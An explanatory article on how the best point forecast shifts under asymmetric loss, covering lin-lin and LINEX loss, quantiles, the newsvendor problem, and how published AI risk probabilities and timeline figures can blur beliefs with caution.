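# Optimal point forecasts under asymmetric loss, and the separation of AI risk estimates from caution

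## Beliefs, losses and reported numbers

A point forecast is a single number that a forecaster reports in place of everything she believes about an uncertain outcome, such as a delivery date, next year's inflation or the height of a flood. The number is often a plain statement of belief, but it may also allow for the harm that errors do, which is frequently greater in one direction than in the other. An engineer who reports a flood height of six metres may expect six metres, or she may expect four and think it prudent to build for six. Any worryingly high figure is ambiguous in the same way. A listener who mistakes a planning figure for an expectation will overrate the danger, and may add a safety margin to a number that already has one. The opposite mistake may lead a listener to dismiss a real estimate as mere caution.

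Behind every such number stand the forecaster's beliefs and the costs of getting it wrong. Her beliefs form a *predictive distribution*, the full set of probabilities she gives to the possible outcomes. The costs form a *loss function*, a formula giving the cost of each possible *forecast error*, where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. A positive error therefore means that the forecast was too low. (Some authors subtract the other way round, so signs in the literature need checking.) If the outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and L is the loss function, then a forecast f has the *expected loss*

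p₁ · L(y₁ − f) + p₂ · L(y₂ − f) + …

which is the cost of each error weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it. The optimal forecast is the f that makes this sum as small as possible.

Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, requires only that L be zero for a perfect forecast, never be negative, and never decrease as the error grows in either direction. L need not be symmetric, and Granger thought symmetry a poor assumption. For example, arriving 10 minutes early for an airplane and arriving 10 minutes late do not lead to the same loss.

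### Two people on the same road

In *Travel Time Reliability*, its guidance for road agencies, the Federal Highway Administration advises allowing 28 minutes for an example trip that averages 20, so that the driver arrives on time 95% of the time. The agency prefers this kind of measure to the standard deviation partly because the standard deviation treats early and late arrivals alike, while the public minds late ones much more.

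Suppose two people are about to drive to the airport. Out of every 20 drives, both expect four to take 16 minutes, seven to take 18, five to take 20, and one each to take 22, 24, 28 and 36. (These numbers are invented, but as in the agency's example, they average 20 minutes, and 28 minutes is enough on 19 drives out of 20.) One of them has a flight to catch, and for her a minute late is 15 times as bad as a minute spent waiting at the gate. The other is picking up a friend, and minds waiting a minute in the car park as much as keeping the friend waiting a minute. The table gives each person's expected loss for each amount of time they might allow for the drive, counting a minute of their own waiting as 1. The last column gives the expected squared error, for someone whose loss grows with the square of the error.

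| Minutes allowed | Collecting a friend | Catching a flight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | **2.8** | 36.4 | 25.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 24.0 | **21.6** |
| 24 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 37.6 |
| 28 | 8.8 | **14.4** | 85.6 |
| 36 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 277.6 |

The entry for the passenger who allows 28 minutes, for example, is her average loss over 20 drives. She arrives early on 18 of them, by 168 minutes in total, and 8 minutes late on one. Each early minute adds 1 to her loss and each late minute adds 15, so her total loss is 168 + 120 = 288, or 14.4 per drive. No other allowance gives her a lower average loss.

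The friend's driver says 18 minutes and the passenger says 28, though they agree about the traffic. Anyone who took these numbers as their beliefs would conclude that the passenger expects much worse traffic. Her record would also look bad, since she arrives eight minutes early on average. But she has made no mistake, because she allows the extra time on purpose.

The 28 minutes could be called a plan rather than a forecast, and in ordinary speech the verb usually marks the difference: "allow 28 minutes" is advice, while "it takes 18" is a prediction. But most numbers that reach a headline or a briefing note have lost their verb, so readers may not be able to tell which kind they are.

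### Functionals

A rule that turns a distribution into one number is a *functional*. The *mean* is the average of the outcomes, weighted by probability, which is 20 minutes for the drive. A *quantile* is the value at or below which a stated share of the distribution lies, so 28 minutes is the 95% quantile, or 95th percentile. The *median* is the 50% quantile, here 18 minutes. Each of the three is the best number to report under one of the loss functions in the table.

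The mean is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. The expected squared error of a forecast equals the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, but she can reduce the distance to zero by forecasting the mean. In the table, the variance is 21.6, and an allowance of 28 minutes, which is eight minutes from the mean, adds 64 to it.

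Under absolute error, which counts a miss by its size regardless of direction, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by a minute reduces the error by a minute on every drive that would have run longer and adds a minute on every drive that would not. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, which is true until the forecast reaches the median. When late minutes are penalized more heavily than early ones, the same balancing gives a higher forecast, which is why the passenger chooses 28. Her loss function, linear on both sides with unequal slopes, is called lin-lin loss. Another standard choice, LINEX loss, grows roughly exponentially on the more heavily penalized side and roughly linearly on the other.

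None of these functionals is the correct one in general. Squared error dominates in research, which Granger attributes largely to its convenient mathematics. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) reviews the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* and finds 32 papers that scored forecasts by an average error. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 used absolute error and 8 used absolute percentage error, with some using several. The choice can matter a great deal when the distribution is skewed. Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset value and worked out the best forecasts for someone who knows exactly how the values arise. With the mean scaled to 1, the best forecast is 0.455 under absolute error and 2.366 under relative error, which divides the size of the miss by the forecast. The same beliefs can therefore lead to reported numbers that differ by a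 factor of about five.

Scoring forecasts of one functional, such as the mean, with a loss function suited to another, such as the median, can give misleading rankings. Over 100,000 simulated days, Gneiting compared a statistician who reported the true mean each day with a pessimist who always reported 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster who knew what the statistician knew but reported the median would have scored 0.86. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their errors will be scored or which functional to report.

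Surveys typically ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so one respondent may give a mean, another a median, and another a higher or lower quantile because errors in one direction would hurt her more. The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects both point predictions and probabilities for growth and inflation, which allows the two to be compared. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) found that most point predictions were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. The rest tended to be more favourable about the economy than the forecaster's own probabilities were. So a forecast that departs from the forecaster's beliefs is not necessarily more cautious than they are. Nor does such a gap prove that the forecaster considered errors in one direction worse,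 since people also give inconsistent answers through carelessness.

### Quantities and events

A forecaster's beliefs about a quantity such as a travel time, a date or a death toll usually spread over many values, and caution can change which one she chooses. The direction of the change depends on which end of the range is dangerous. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives the example of a product whose time to failure has a mean of 6.00 months, a median of 5.67 and a 10th percentile of 3.15. Someone who must have a spare part ready will plan around 3.15 months. A prudent planner looks to the upper end for a death toll and to the early end for the arrival date of a dangerous technology, so an early date may be a planning figure just as a high toll may.

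Reports of forecast dates can also omit which functional was used, even when caution plays no part. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, came out in April 2025. While the team was writing it, team member Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion" slipped from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team left the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. By January 2026 his median for artificial general intelligence was December 2030. Several newspapers then reported a dramatic delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that they had compared an old mode with newer figures based on medians. The median had moved by two to three years, and measuring from the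 old mode adds another year. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The mode has a further drawback for anyone who wants to check forecasters afterwards. Taggart and colleagues note that no scoring formula makes it the uniquely best number to report. They also prove that if scoring has to stop at a fixed date, before some of the events have happened, quantiles can still be scored soundly but means cannot. That is a good reason to ask for medians and percentiles when the event may be decades away.

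An event is different because it either happens or does not, so a forecaster's whole belief about it is one probability, her *credence*. Suppose her credence in some disaster is 10%. If she writes 1 for "it happens" and 0 for "it does not", the mean of her distribution is 0.1, the median is 0, and the 95% quantile is 1. Using the cautious 95% quantile means acting as though the disaster will happen, for example by buying insurance or postponing the launch. No quantile of her distribution equals 0.3. If she says 30% "to be on the safe side", she is not reporting her credence or telling anyone what precaution to take. Proper scoring rules, the standard way to score probabilities, give her the best expected score when she reports her credence, although she could invent a loss function that rewards her for saying 30%. On the usual view, which some philosophers dispute, caution about an event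 should therefore affect the choice of what to do, not the probability.

The line between the two kinds of forecast depends partly on wording. A death toll is a quantity, while "more than a million deaths" is an event whose probability follows from the distribution of the toll. A lower threshold gives a higher probability, so the choice of threshold affects how alarming the answer sounds without changing anyone's beliefs.

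### Figures about AI risk

Published figures about AI are mostly event forecasts, and readers use them both as evidence and as grounds for action. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The definition of catastrophe covered more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial loss, which is a much lower bar. MIT Sloan's account of the study places the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Whether a risk is tolerable depends on its probability and on a judgment of how much it is worth to avoid the losses. When an estimate is presented together with that judgment, a respondent who thinks governments should act has a motive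 to answer high, and a reader who distrusts the recommendation has a motive to discount the estimate.

The confusion matters because the reported probabilities are large. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that an estimate of 10% for human extinction over a few decades would by itself make the issue a top priority for society, though it disputes such estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the essay describes as the most careful exercise of its kind, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The essay also conjectures that forecasters who are unsure of their own probability choose the upper end of their range, because some scoring rules penalize a low number so heavily when the rare event occurs.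 It acknowledges, however, that it is unclear what forecasters report when they are very uncertain.

Some of the spread in AI risk estimates may come from people answering different questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, and he suggests that imprecise terms may account for part of such disagreement. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. The evidence positively supports a star only to one in six, since only one side certainly has one, but the plausibility of a star is four in six, since the three hidden sides might all have one. All three numbers are defensible and come from the same state of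 knowledge, with no losses involved. Similarly, a regulator who receives only a reported 25% for a catastrophe cannot tell whether it is the speaker's credence, the highest probability the evidence leaves open, or the level of danger the speaker wants governments to prepare for.

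## Why the best forecast under unequal costs is biased

In statistics, a forecast is *biased* if its errors do not average to zero over many occasions. Bias in this sense is not always a fault. Airline passengers, for example, deliberately arrive early on average.

Moving the best forecast slightly up or down makes almost no difference to the expected loss, because the added loss in some outcomes cancels the reduced loss in others. Granger writes this as the condition that L′(e), the rate at which the loss changes as the error e grows, must average zero over the predictive distribution. Under squared error, L′(e) is 2e, so the errors themselves must average zero, and only the mean achieves that. Under most other loss functions, the forecast that meets the condition has an average error that isn't zero, so it is biased.

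### Granger's constant

Granger had worked out a simple version of the adjustment thirty years earlier. *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001) considers a process, which is a sequence of values over time, such as monthly sales. If the process is Gaussian, so that the forecaster's uncertainty always follows a normal curve, the optimal forecast is the conditional mean plus a constant. The *conditional mean* is the mean given everything the forecaster knows when she makes the forecast, so it changes from month to month as news comes in, while the constant stays the same. Granger called adding a constant useful but suboptimal as a general method for other processes.

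He also proved that the constant is zero under symmetric loss in fairly general conditions. If the distribution is symmetric too, the mean is the best forecast when either the distribution has a single peak, as the normal curve does, or each extra unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. When neither condition holds, another forecast can be better. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the loss from an error is the square root of its size. Forecasting the mean, 5, gives a loss of 2.24 in either case, while forecasting 0 or 10 gives an average loss of 1.58.

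### Letting the uncertainty vary

Granger's result has two limits, according to *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997). The result assumes a Gaussian process, which has a constant forecast-error variance, whereas economic and financial series commonly go through calm and turbulent periods. It also assumes that the loss depends only on the forecast error, so a forecast that is ten too low incurs the same loss whether the outcome was 50 or 5,000. The paper's first two propositions allow the variance to change over time but keep the assumption about the loss.

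Proposition 1 assumes that the variable is normal given what the forecaster knows at the time, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that may both change from one period to the next. For any loss that depends only on the error, the optimal forecast is μ plus a correction that depends only on the loss function and the current variance. Proposition 2 drops the assumption of normality. The optimal forecast is still the mean plus a correction, but the correction now depends on the loss function and every feature of the distribution other than its mean, such as its spread and skewness.

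The proof takes a few lines. Any outcome equals the mean plus a surprise, Y = μ + X, and any forecast equals the mean plus some correction, f = μ + c. The forecast error is therefore

(μ + X) − (μ + c) = X − c

and μ has dropped out. To choose the best c, the forecaster needs to know her loss function and the distribution of the surprise, and nothing else. If the surprise is normal, its average is zero by construction, so its variance is the only thing left to know. Otherwise the rest of its shape matters as well.

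Two forecasters with the same loss function and the same uncertainty therefore add the same amount, not the same percentage, to their mean forecasts, even if one expects 100 and the other expects 500. Cautious figures often lie further above the mean when the mean is high, but that is because larger quantities tend to be more uncertain.

The loss function determines how quickly the correction grows with the spread. Granger's 1999 paper considers losses for which doubling every error multiplies every cost by the same factor, such as squared error and the passenger's lin-lin loss. For these losses, the correction is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation σ as long as the distribution keeps its shape and only its mean and width change. Under LINEX loss the correction grows faster.

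### LINEX loss

The LINEX loss function is

L(e) = b · [exp(a·e) − a·e − 1]

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x, and e is the forecast error. The positive number b sets the units of cost. The number a sets the direction and degree of the asymmetry. When a is positive, the exponential side is the one where the forecast was too low. A negative a reverses the two sides.

With a = 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.72b for a forecast 10 units too low and 0.37b for one 10 units too high, a ratio of about two. For errors of 30 units, the losses are 16.1b and 2.0b, a ratio of nearly eight.

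Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits the function to the economist Hal Varian, who introduced it in the 1970s in a study of real estate assessment. Zellner defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so his formulas have the opposite signs from those below.

To find the best forecast, write E[…] for the average over the forecaster's predictive distribution. The expected loss of a forecast f is

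b · { exp(−a·f) · E[exp(a·Y)] − a·(μ − f) − 1 }

Raising f makes the first term smaller, because it reduces the danger of being too low, and makes the second term larger, because it adds to the usual cost of being too high. The two effects balance when exp(a·f) = E[exp(a·Y)]. Taking logarithms gives the optimal forecast:

f = (1/a) · ln E[exp(a·Y)]

The forecaster applies an exponential function to each possible outcome, averages the results, and then undoes the transformation. When a is positive, high outcomes count for more in this average than in an ordinary one, so the forecast lies above the mean.

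If Y is normal the average has a simple form. Multiplying a bell curve centred on μ by exp(a·y) produces another bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + aσ² and scaled by the factor exp(aμ + a²σ²/2). That factor is E[exp(a·Y)]. Its logarithm divided by a is

f = μ + (a/2) · σ²

The optimal forecast is the mean plus half of a times the variance.

### The same expectation with more uncertainty

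Suppose the mean is 100 and a = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 10, the variance is 100 and the best forecast is 105. Raising the standard deviation to 20 raises the variance to 400 and the best forecast to 120, although the mean is still 100.

The table gives the expected loss, in units of b, for the best forecast, the unadjusted mean, and a forecaster who always adds 5.

| Standard deviation | Best forecast | Loss at the best forecast | Loss at the mean (100) | Loss at a fixed 105 |
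|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101.25 | **0.13** | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 105 | **0.50** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 120 | **2.00** | 6.39 | 3.98 |

The entries come from the formula for expected loss when a forecaster adds c to the mean, exp(a²σ²/2 − a·c) + a·c − 1. With a = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 20, a²σ²/2 is 2. Adding nothing gives an expected loss of exp(2) − 1, or 6.39. Adding 5 gives exp(1.5) + 0.5 − 1, or 3.98, and adding the optimal 20 gives exp(0) + 2 − 1, or 2.

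Christoffersen and Diebold call the fixed correction *pseudo-optimal*. It suits the long-run average variance but ignores whether the variance is currently higher or lower. When the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, adding 5 to the mean still gives a lower expected loss than reporting the mean, but the loss is about twice the minimum possible. When the standard deviation is unusually low, even a carefully chosen fixed safety margin can do worse than no margin. In this example that happens below about 6.9, where the right correction is so small that adding 5 overshoots it badly.

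The table also shows that readers can't work out what a forecaster expects from a loss-adjusted figure alone. Such a figure has been moved away from the central estimate because one kind of error is more harmful. Suppose the published figure rises from 105 one year to 120 the next. The forecaster may now expect 115 instead of 100, with the same uncertainty as before. She may still expect 100 but be twice as uncertain. Or her beliefs may be unchanged, and she may now consider a forecast that is too low much more harmful, which raises the parameter a from 0.1 to 0.4. Each of these changes produces exactly 120. Under LINEX loss with a positive a, wider uncertainty is enough to raise the reported number. If a forecast that is too high is the more dangerous error, as it is for someone predicting when a machine will need a spare part, a is negative and the reported number falls as uncertainty widens.

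A listener can't solve the problem by treating the forecast as a fixed percentile either. With a standard deviation of 10, the outcome exceeds the forecast of 105 about 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, it exceeds the forecast of 120 about 16% of the time. The forecaster's attitude to errors is the same in both cases, but her forecast is at a higher percentile in the second.

Christoffersen and Diebold equivalently describe the loss-adjusted forecast as the ordinary mean of a shifted variable, the original plus (a/2)·σ². If that shift is 5, a cautious forecaster who expects 100 reports the same number as an incautious one who expects 105.

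The same effect can make the optimal forecast change over time even when the expected value is constant. Christoffersen and Diebold (1994), in an earlier and longer version of their paper, applied the theory to a GARCH process, a standard model of financial returns in which large surprises tend to follow large surprises. Such a series can be white noise, meaning that its values are uncorrelated with earlier ones. A forecaster who minimizes squared error would then report the same number every day, but one with asymmetric loss would change hers daily because she can use past surprises to estimate tomorrow's volatility.

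The variance in the formula includes the forecaster's uncertainty as well as the randomness of the world. When the economist in Zellner's example predicts a new value from a relationship estimated on a limited sample, the variance combines the random scatter of individual values with uncertainty about the relationship. An economist with less data would therefore add a larger correction than one with more data, even if their central estimates were the same. Zellner concludes that bias in actual forecasts is not necessarily evidence of irrationality.

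### Small asymmetries, and how to choose a

When a is small, LINEX loss is almost the same as squared error. For a small number x, exp(x) is close to 1 + x + x²/2. Putting a·e in place of x in the loss function gives

b · [1 + a·e + a²e²/2 − a·e − 1] = (b·a²/2) · e²

When a is close to zero, the constant and linear terms cancel, leaving roughly a fixed multiple of the squared error. The multiple does not change which forecast has the lowest expected loss, so the best forecast is close to the mean. The correction, (a/2)·σ², also shrinks towards zero as a does.

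Whether a counts as small depends on the size of the likely errors and on the units, since 0.1 per minute is the same as 6 per hour. Multiplying a by the standard deviation accounts for both. If that product is 0.1, reporting the unadjusted mean gives an expected loss about a quarter of one percent above the minimum. If it is 1, as in the second row of the table, the expected loss is 30% above the minimum, and if it is 2, the expected loss is more than three times the minimum.

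Choosing a is difficult in practice. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) lists three approaches from earlier work: asking experts, trying a grid of values and keeping the one with the lowest expected loss, and fixing a plausible value in advance. It notes that a value chosen for one problem gives little guidance for another. Asking people is also difficult because, in LINEX, a alone sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high for errors of every size. Someone who says that being 10 too low is about twice as bad as being 10 too high has implicitly chosen a = 0.1. That value also makes being too low nearly eight times as bad at 30 units and about 36 times as bad at 50 units, whether or not she agrees with those ratios.

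### Outcomes that are not normal

Adding (a/2)·σ² to the mean is exact for a normal distribution. For other distributions it's an approximation that works when the variance is small, as *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) notes when discussing how to predict the height of a flood crest. The paper uses LINEX loss because protecting against a flood often costs much less than recovering from one, so its predictions are deliberately above the mean.

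The approximation can fail for the drive to the airport, which has a mean of 20 minutes and a variance of 21.6, because one journey in 20 takes 36 minutes. If the passenger had LINEX loss with a = 0.1, the approximate rule would give 21.1 minutes and the exact formula 21.5. With a = 0.3, the approximate rule gives 23.2 and the exact formula 26.7, and the 36-minute journey supplies more than 80% of the average in the exact formula. A forecaster who left that journey out because it is rare would report a much lower number. With some heavy-tailed distributions, the average is infinite and the exact formula gives no forecast.

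### Costs that depend on more than the error

Granger's result also assumes that the loss depends only on the error, and this second limit is harder to avoid. Suppose a town has a six-metre flood wall. A forecast of 5.0 metres for a flood that reaches 5.5 does little harm, but a forecast of 5.7 for a flood that reaches 6.2 leaves people unprepared when water comes over the wall, even though both forecasts are half a metre too low. The best correction for the town therefore depends on how close the expected height is to the top of the wall, whereas in Granger's result the correction does not depend on the mean.

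Christoffersen and Diebold relax this limit by treating the best forecast as an unknown function of the mean and variance and approximating it with a weighted sum of six terms: a constant, the mean, the variance, the squares of the mean and variance, and their product. They then simulate a very long series of outcomes and search for the six coefficients that give the lowest total loss. Under technical conditions, the resulting forecast approaches the best one in this six-term family as the simulated series gets longer (Proposition 3). If the loss depends only on the error, the forecaster can leave out the square of the mean and the product term in advance (Proposition 1). She can also add terms for skewness and tail weight to allow for distributions that aren't normal.

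A forecaster can choose a single forecast by comparing the expected losses of the numbers she might report, as in the table for the drive to the airport. This method needs the whole predictive distribution, which is why Granger recommends that forecasters supply it. A reader with unusual costs cannot make this comparison from the mean alone.

When the cost depends on more than the error, unequal costs don't always lead to a biased forecast. Diebold (2014), in *A Mind-Blowing Optimal Prediction Result*, describes the belief that asymmetric loss always makes the optimal forecast biased as a false "folk theorem". One counterexample is the loss function

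L = y/f − ln(y/f) − 1

for quantities that are always positive, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 100. A forecast of 50 costs 0.31 and a forecast of 150 costs 0.07, so being 50 too low is more than four times as bad as being 50 too high. Yet the best forecast is the mean. Raising the forecast slightly changes the loss at a rate of (f − y)/f². The f² is the same whatever the outcome turns out to be, so the gains and harms balance exactly when f − y averages zero.

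This function belongs to the Bregman family, which contains every loss function under which the mean is the best forecast for any distribution. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, plots several members of the family, some of them strongly asymmetric. He also cites the statistician Leonard Savage's result that squared error is the only member, apart from changes of scale, whose loss depends only on the difference between outcome and forecast. So if a forecaster's loss depends only on that difference and she minds errors in one direction more, the mean is not guaranteed to be her best forecast. If her loss depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, as in the counterexample, the mean may be her best forecast even though she minds one kind of error much more.

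## Quantile forecasts and the newsvendor problem

Under lin-lin loss the best forecast is always a quantile, and which quantile it is depends only on how the two kinds of error compare in cost. The loss is

a · (y − f) if the outcome y is above the forecast f

b · (f − y) if the outcome is at or below the forecast

where a is the cost per unit of forecasting too low and b is the cost per unit of forecasting too high. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of LINEX loss.) For the airport passenger, a is 15 and b is 1.

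### Deriving the best forecast

Call the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast the *shortfall*, and the amount by which the forecast exceeds the outcome the *excess*. One of the two is always zero. The expected loss is

a · (average shortfall) + b · (average excess)

Suppose the forecaster raises f by a tiny amount d. If the outcome lies above f, the shortfall shrinks by d and she saves a·d. If the outcome lies at or below f, the excess grows by d and she loses b·d. Writing P(Y ≤ f) for the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast, the expected loss changes, per unit of d, by

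−a · [1 − P(Y ≤ f)] + b · P(Y ≤ f)

When f is very low this is close to −a, so raising the forecast helps. As f rises, P(Y ≤ f) rises too, and the saving shrinks until it reaches zero. Beyond that point, raising the forecast further does harm. Setting the expression to zero gives (a + b) · P(Y ≤ f) = a, or

P(Y ≤ f) = a/(a + b)

The best forecast is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile. For the passenger, a/(a + b) is 15/16, or 93.75%. She expects 90% of her drives to take 24 minutes or less and 95% to take 28 minutes or less, so 28 minutes is the first allowance that covers at least 93.75% of them.

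The derivation does not assume a normal distribution. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that this makes lin-lin loss much easier to use than LINEX when the distribution is not normal. The forecaster plots the cumulative distribution, finds a/(a + b) on the vertical axis, and reads the forecast off the horizontal axis.

A quantile also doesn't depend on how extreme the outcomes beyond it are. If the passenger's longest drive took 360 minutes instead of 36, she would expect to lose much more, but she would still allow 28 minutes, because a 29th minute would still help on only one drive in 20. A high percentile can therefore be less cautious than the mean. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an accident will send 1,000 people to hospital and a 95% chance that it will send nobody. The mean is 50 patients, but the 90th percentile is zero. A planner who thinks a missing bed is nine times as bad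 as an unused one should prepare no beds. If she thinks it is more than 19 times as bad, she should prepare all 1,000.

### From a cost ratio to a number

The best forecast depends on a and b only through their ratio, since doubling both simply doubles every loss. The table lists some ratios with their percentiles and the corresponding forecasts for a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

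| Cost of being too low, relative to too high | Percentile | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 100.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 75th | 106.7 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 112.8 |
| 19 to 1 | 95th | 116.4 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 123.3 |

With a = 9 and b = 1, reporting the mean gives an average shortfall of 3.99 and an average excess of 3.99, for an expected loss of 9 × 3.99 + 3.99 = 39.9. Reporting 112.8 cuts the average shortfall to 0.47 and raises the average excess to 13.3, so the expected loss falls to 17.5. For any normal distribution, the best report at this ratio is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

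In the table, the forecast changes slowly with the ratio. Making a low forecast 99 times as costly as a high one, instead of nine times, adds about 10 units. A planner who knows her costs only roughly can therefore choose a reasonable forecast. Inferring her costs from the forecast is harder, because a forecast of 116.4 instead of 112.8 implies a ratio more than twice as high.

### Ordering stock before demand is known

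A shop that must order its stock in advance faces the same problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a teaching note, is named after a street vendor who buys newspapers each morning without knowing how many people will want one. In one example, a gift shop orders dated silver ornaments in July for $55 each and sells them for $80. Any left at Christmas sell for $40 in January. The shop loses $25 in profit for each ornament it is short and $15 for each one left over.

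The shop expects demand for 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling before Christmas, so ordering it adds an expected 0.55 × $25 − 0.45 × $15, or $7. The eighth has only a 25% chance, so ordering it would lose $5 on average. The shop should order seven, for an expected profit of $149.

The *critical fractile* is the cost of one unit too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of one unit too many. Here it is 25/40, or 62.5%, and seven is the smallest order that meets demand with at least that probability. It is the a/(a + b) of lin-lin loss, with the order in place of the forecast. (The teaching note gives the name to the remaining share, 37.5%, so the term needs checking in other texts.)

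The newsvendor problem arises whenever someone must decide how much of a resource to have before finding out how much is needed, and knows the consequences of having too much and too little (Porteus, 2008, *The Newsvendor Problem*). In *The mathematical theory of banking*, read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888, Francis Edgeworth studied how much cash a bank should hold to meet unpredictable withdrawals.

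The modern treatment owes much to Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, which *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) credits with one of the first formulations. They had in mind hospitals and government agencies as well as businesses, and reserves of manpower as well as goods. Their general condition allows for bulk discounts and for a fixed penalty whenever stock runs out. Without those two complications, the best stock is the one that runs out with probability

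(cost of buying and holding one unit) / (value lost when one unit is missing)

which is one minus the critical fractile. Their paper goes on to cover stock that can be reordered again and again. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action*, compares it with a study of reserve stocks by Pierre Massé, who worked independently in wartime France. Arrow and his co-authors regretted that they had learned of Massé's work only after finishing their own.

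### Reading a percentile in reverse

A reported quantile also implies a cost ratio. If p is the share of the distribution at or below the reported number, the implied ratio of shortfall cost to excess cost is p/(1 − p). Anyone who reports a 90th percentile acts as if a unit of shortfall were 0.9/0.1, or nine, times as bad as a unit of excess. The Federal Highway Administration advises drivers to allow enough time to be punctual on 95% of trips. A driver who does so acts as if a late minute were 19 times as bad as an early one.

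Arrow and colleagues applied this reading to earlier writers on inventories, who had fixed an acceptable probability of running out without discussing costs. They observed that choosing this probability implies a judgment of how much damage a shortage would do. They added that an organization outside commerce can only roughly estimate that damage, so it should check its estimate by working out how often it would run out if it acted on it.

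In weather forecasting the usual measure is the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss that the protection prevents. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) extends it to people who choose how much protection to buy. If each unit of protection costs C, and each unit by which the outcome exceeds the protection causes a loss L, the best level of protection is the 1 − C/L quantile. When L is ten times C, this is the 90th percentile. Each unit of shortfall then leaves the person worse off by nine times C, because she loses L but saves the C she would have spent on protection.

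Readers can interpret a cautious number if its percentile is named. A forecaster who calls a number the 90th percentile sees a one in ten chance of a higher outcome. The number suits someone for whom underestimating is nine times as bad, per unit of error, as overestimating. Neither conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution.

A reader who knows only the mean and the cautious figure can't recover the ratio. Suppose the mean is 100, the cautious figure is 112.8 and the distribution is normal. If the standard deviation is 10, the ratio is 9 to 1. If it is 5, the figure is at about the 99.5th percentile and the ratio is about 190 to 1. If it is 20, the figure is at about the 74th percentile and the ratio is a little under 3 to 1. The reader also needs either the percentile or enough of the distribution to work it out.

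The ratio found in this way would justify the number, but it may not be the forecaster's own ratio. When a distribution has gaps, as the drive to the airport does, a single number is optimal for a range of ratios. The passenger's 28 minutes would be the best allowance for any ratio between 9 to 1 and 19 to 1. People also make mistakes in choosing the number. In experiments, they tend to order too close to average demand even when they know the distribution.

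Constraints can also mislead someone who infers a seller's losses from its stock levels. In another of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, a newsstand makes $3 on each journal it sells and loses 50 cents on each one it returns, so it should stock each title up to the 86th percentile of demand. If it has room for only 200 copies across its three titles, it does best to stock each one up to about the 72nd percentile. Someone who didn't know about the limit would infer that a missed sale costs the newsstand about 2.6 times as much as a return, when the true ratio is 6 to 1.

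### Costs that are not linear

The a/(a + b) quantile can be the best forecast even when costs are not straight-line. For example, the loss from a flood may depend on the ratio of its height to the forecast, so that a flood of 4 metres after a forecast of 2 is as bad as one of 8 after a forecast of 4. These two errors are the same size in logarithms. If the loss is linear in the logarithms, the a/(a + b) quantile is still the best forecast, because logarithms preserve the order of the outcomes. The same holds for any other change of scale that preserves order. Gneiting cites a theorem that, under technical conditions, no other loss functions make a given quantile the best forecast for every distribution.

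Squared losses fall outside this family. If the loss grows with the square of the error, and forecasting too low is nine times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount, the best forecast is an *expectile*. An expectile balances the average shortfall against the average excess, whereas a quantile balances their probabilities. For a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the best forecast is 108.6, at about the 81st percentile. A reader who assumed lin-lin loss would infer from this forecast a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

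Arrow and colleagues consider a fixed penalty for running out, however many units are missing. An extra unit of stock then helps only if demand exceeds the stock by exactly one unit. The best stock therefore depends on how likely demand is to be just above it, not only on the total probability of running out.

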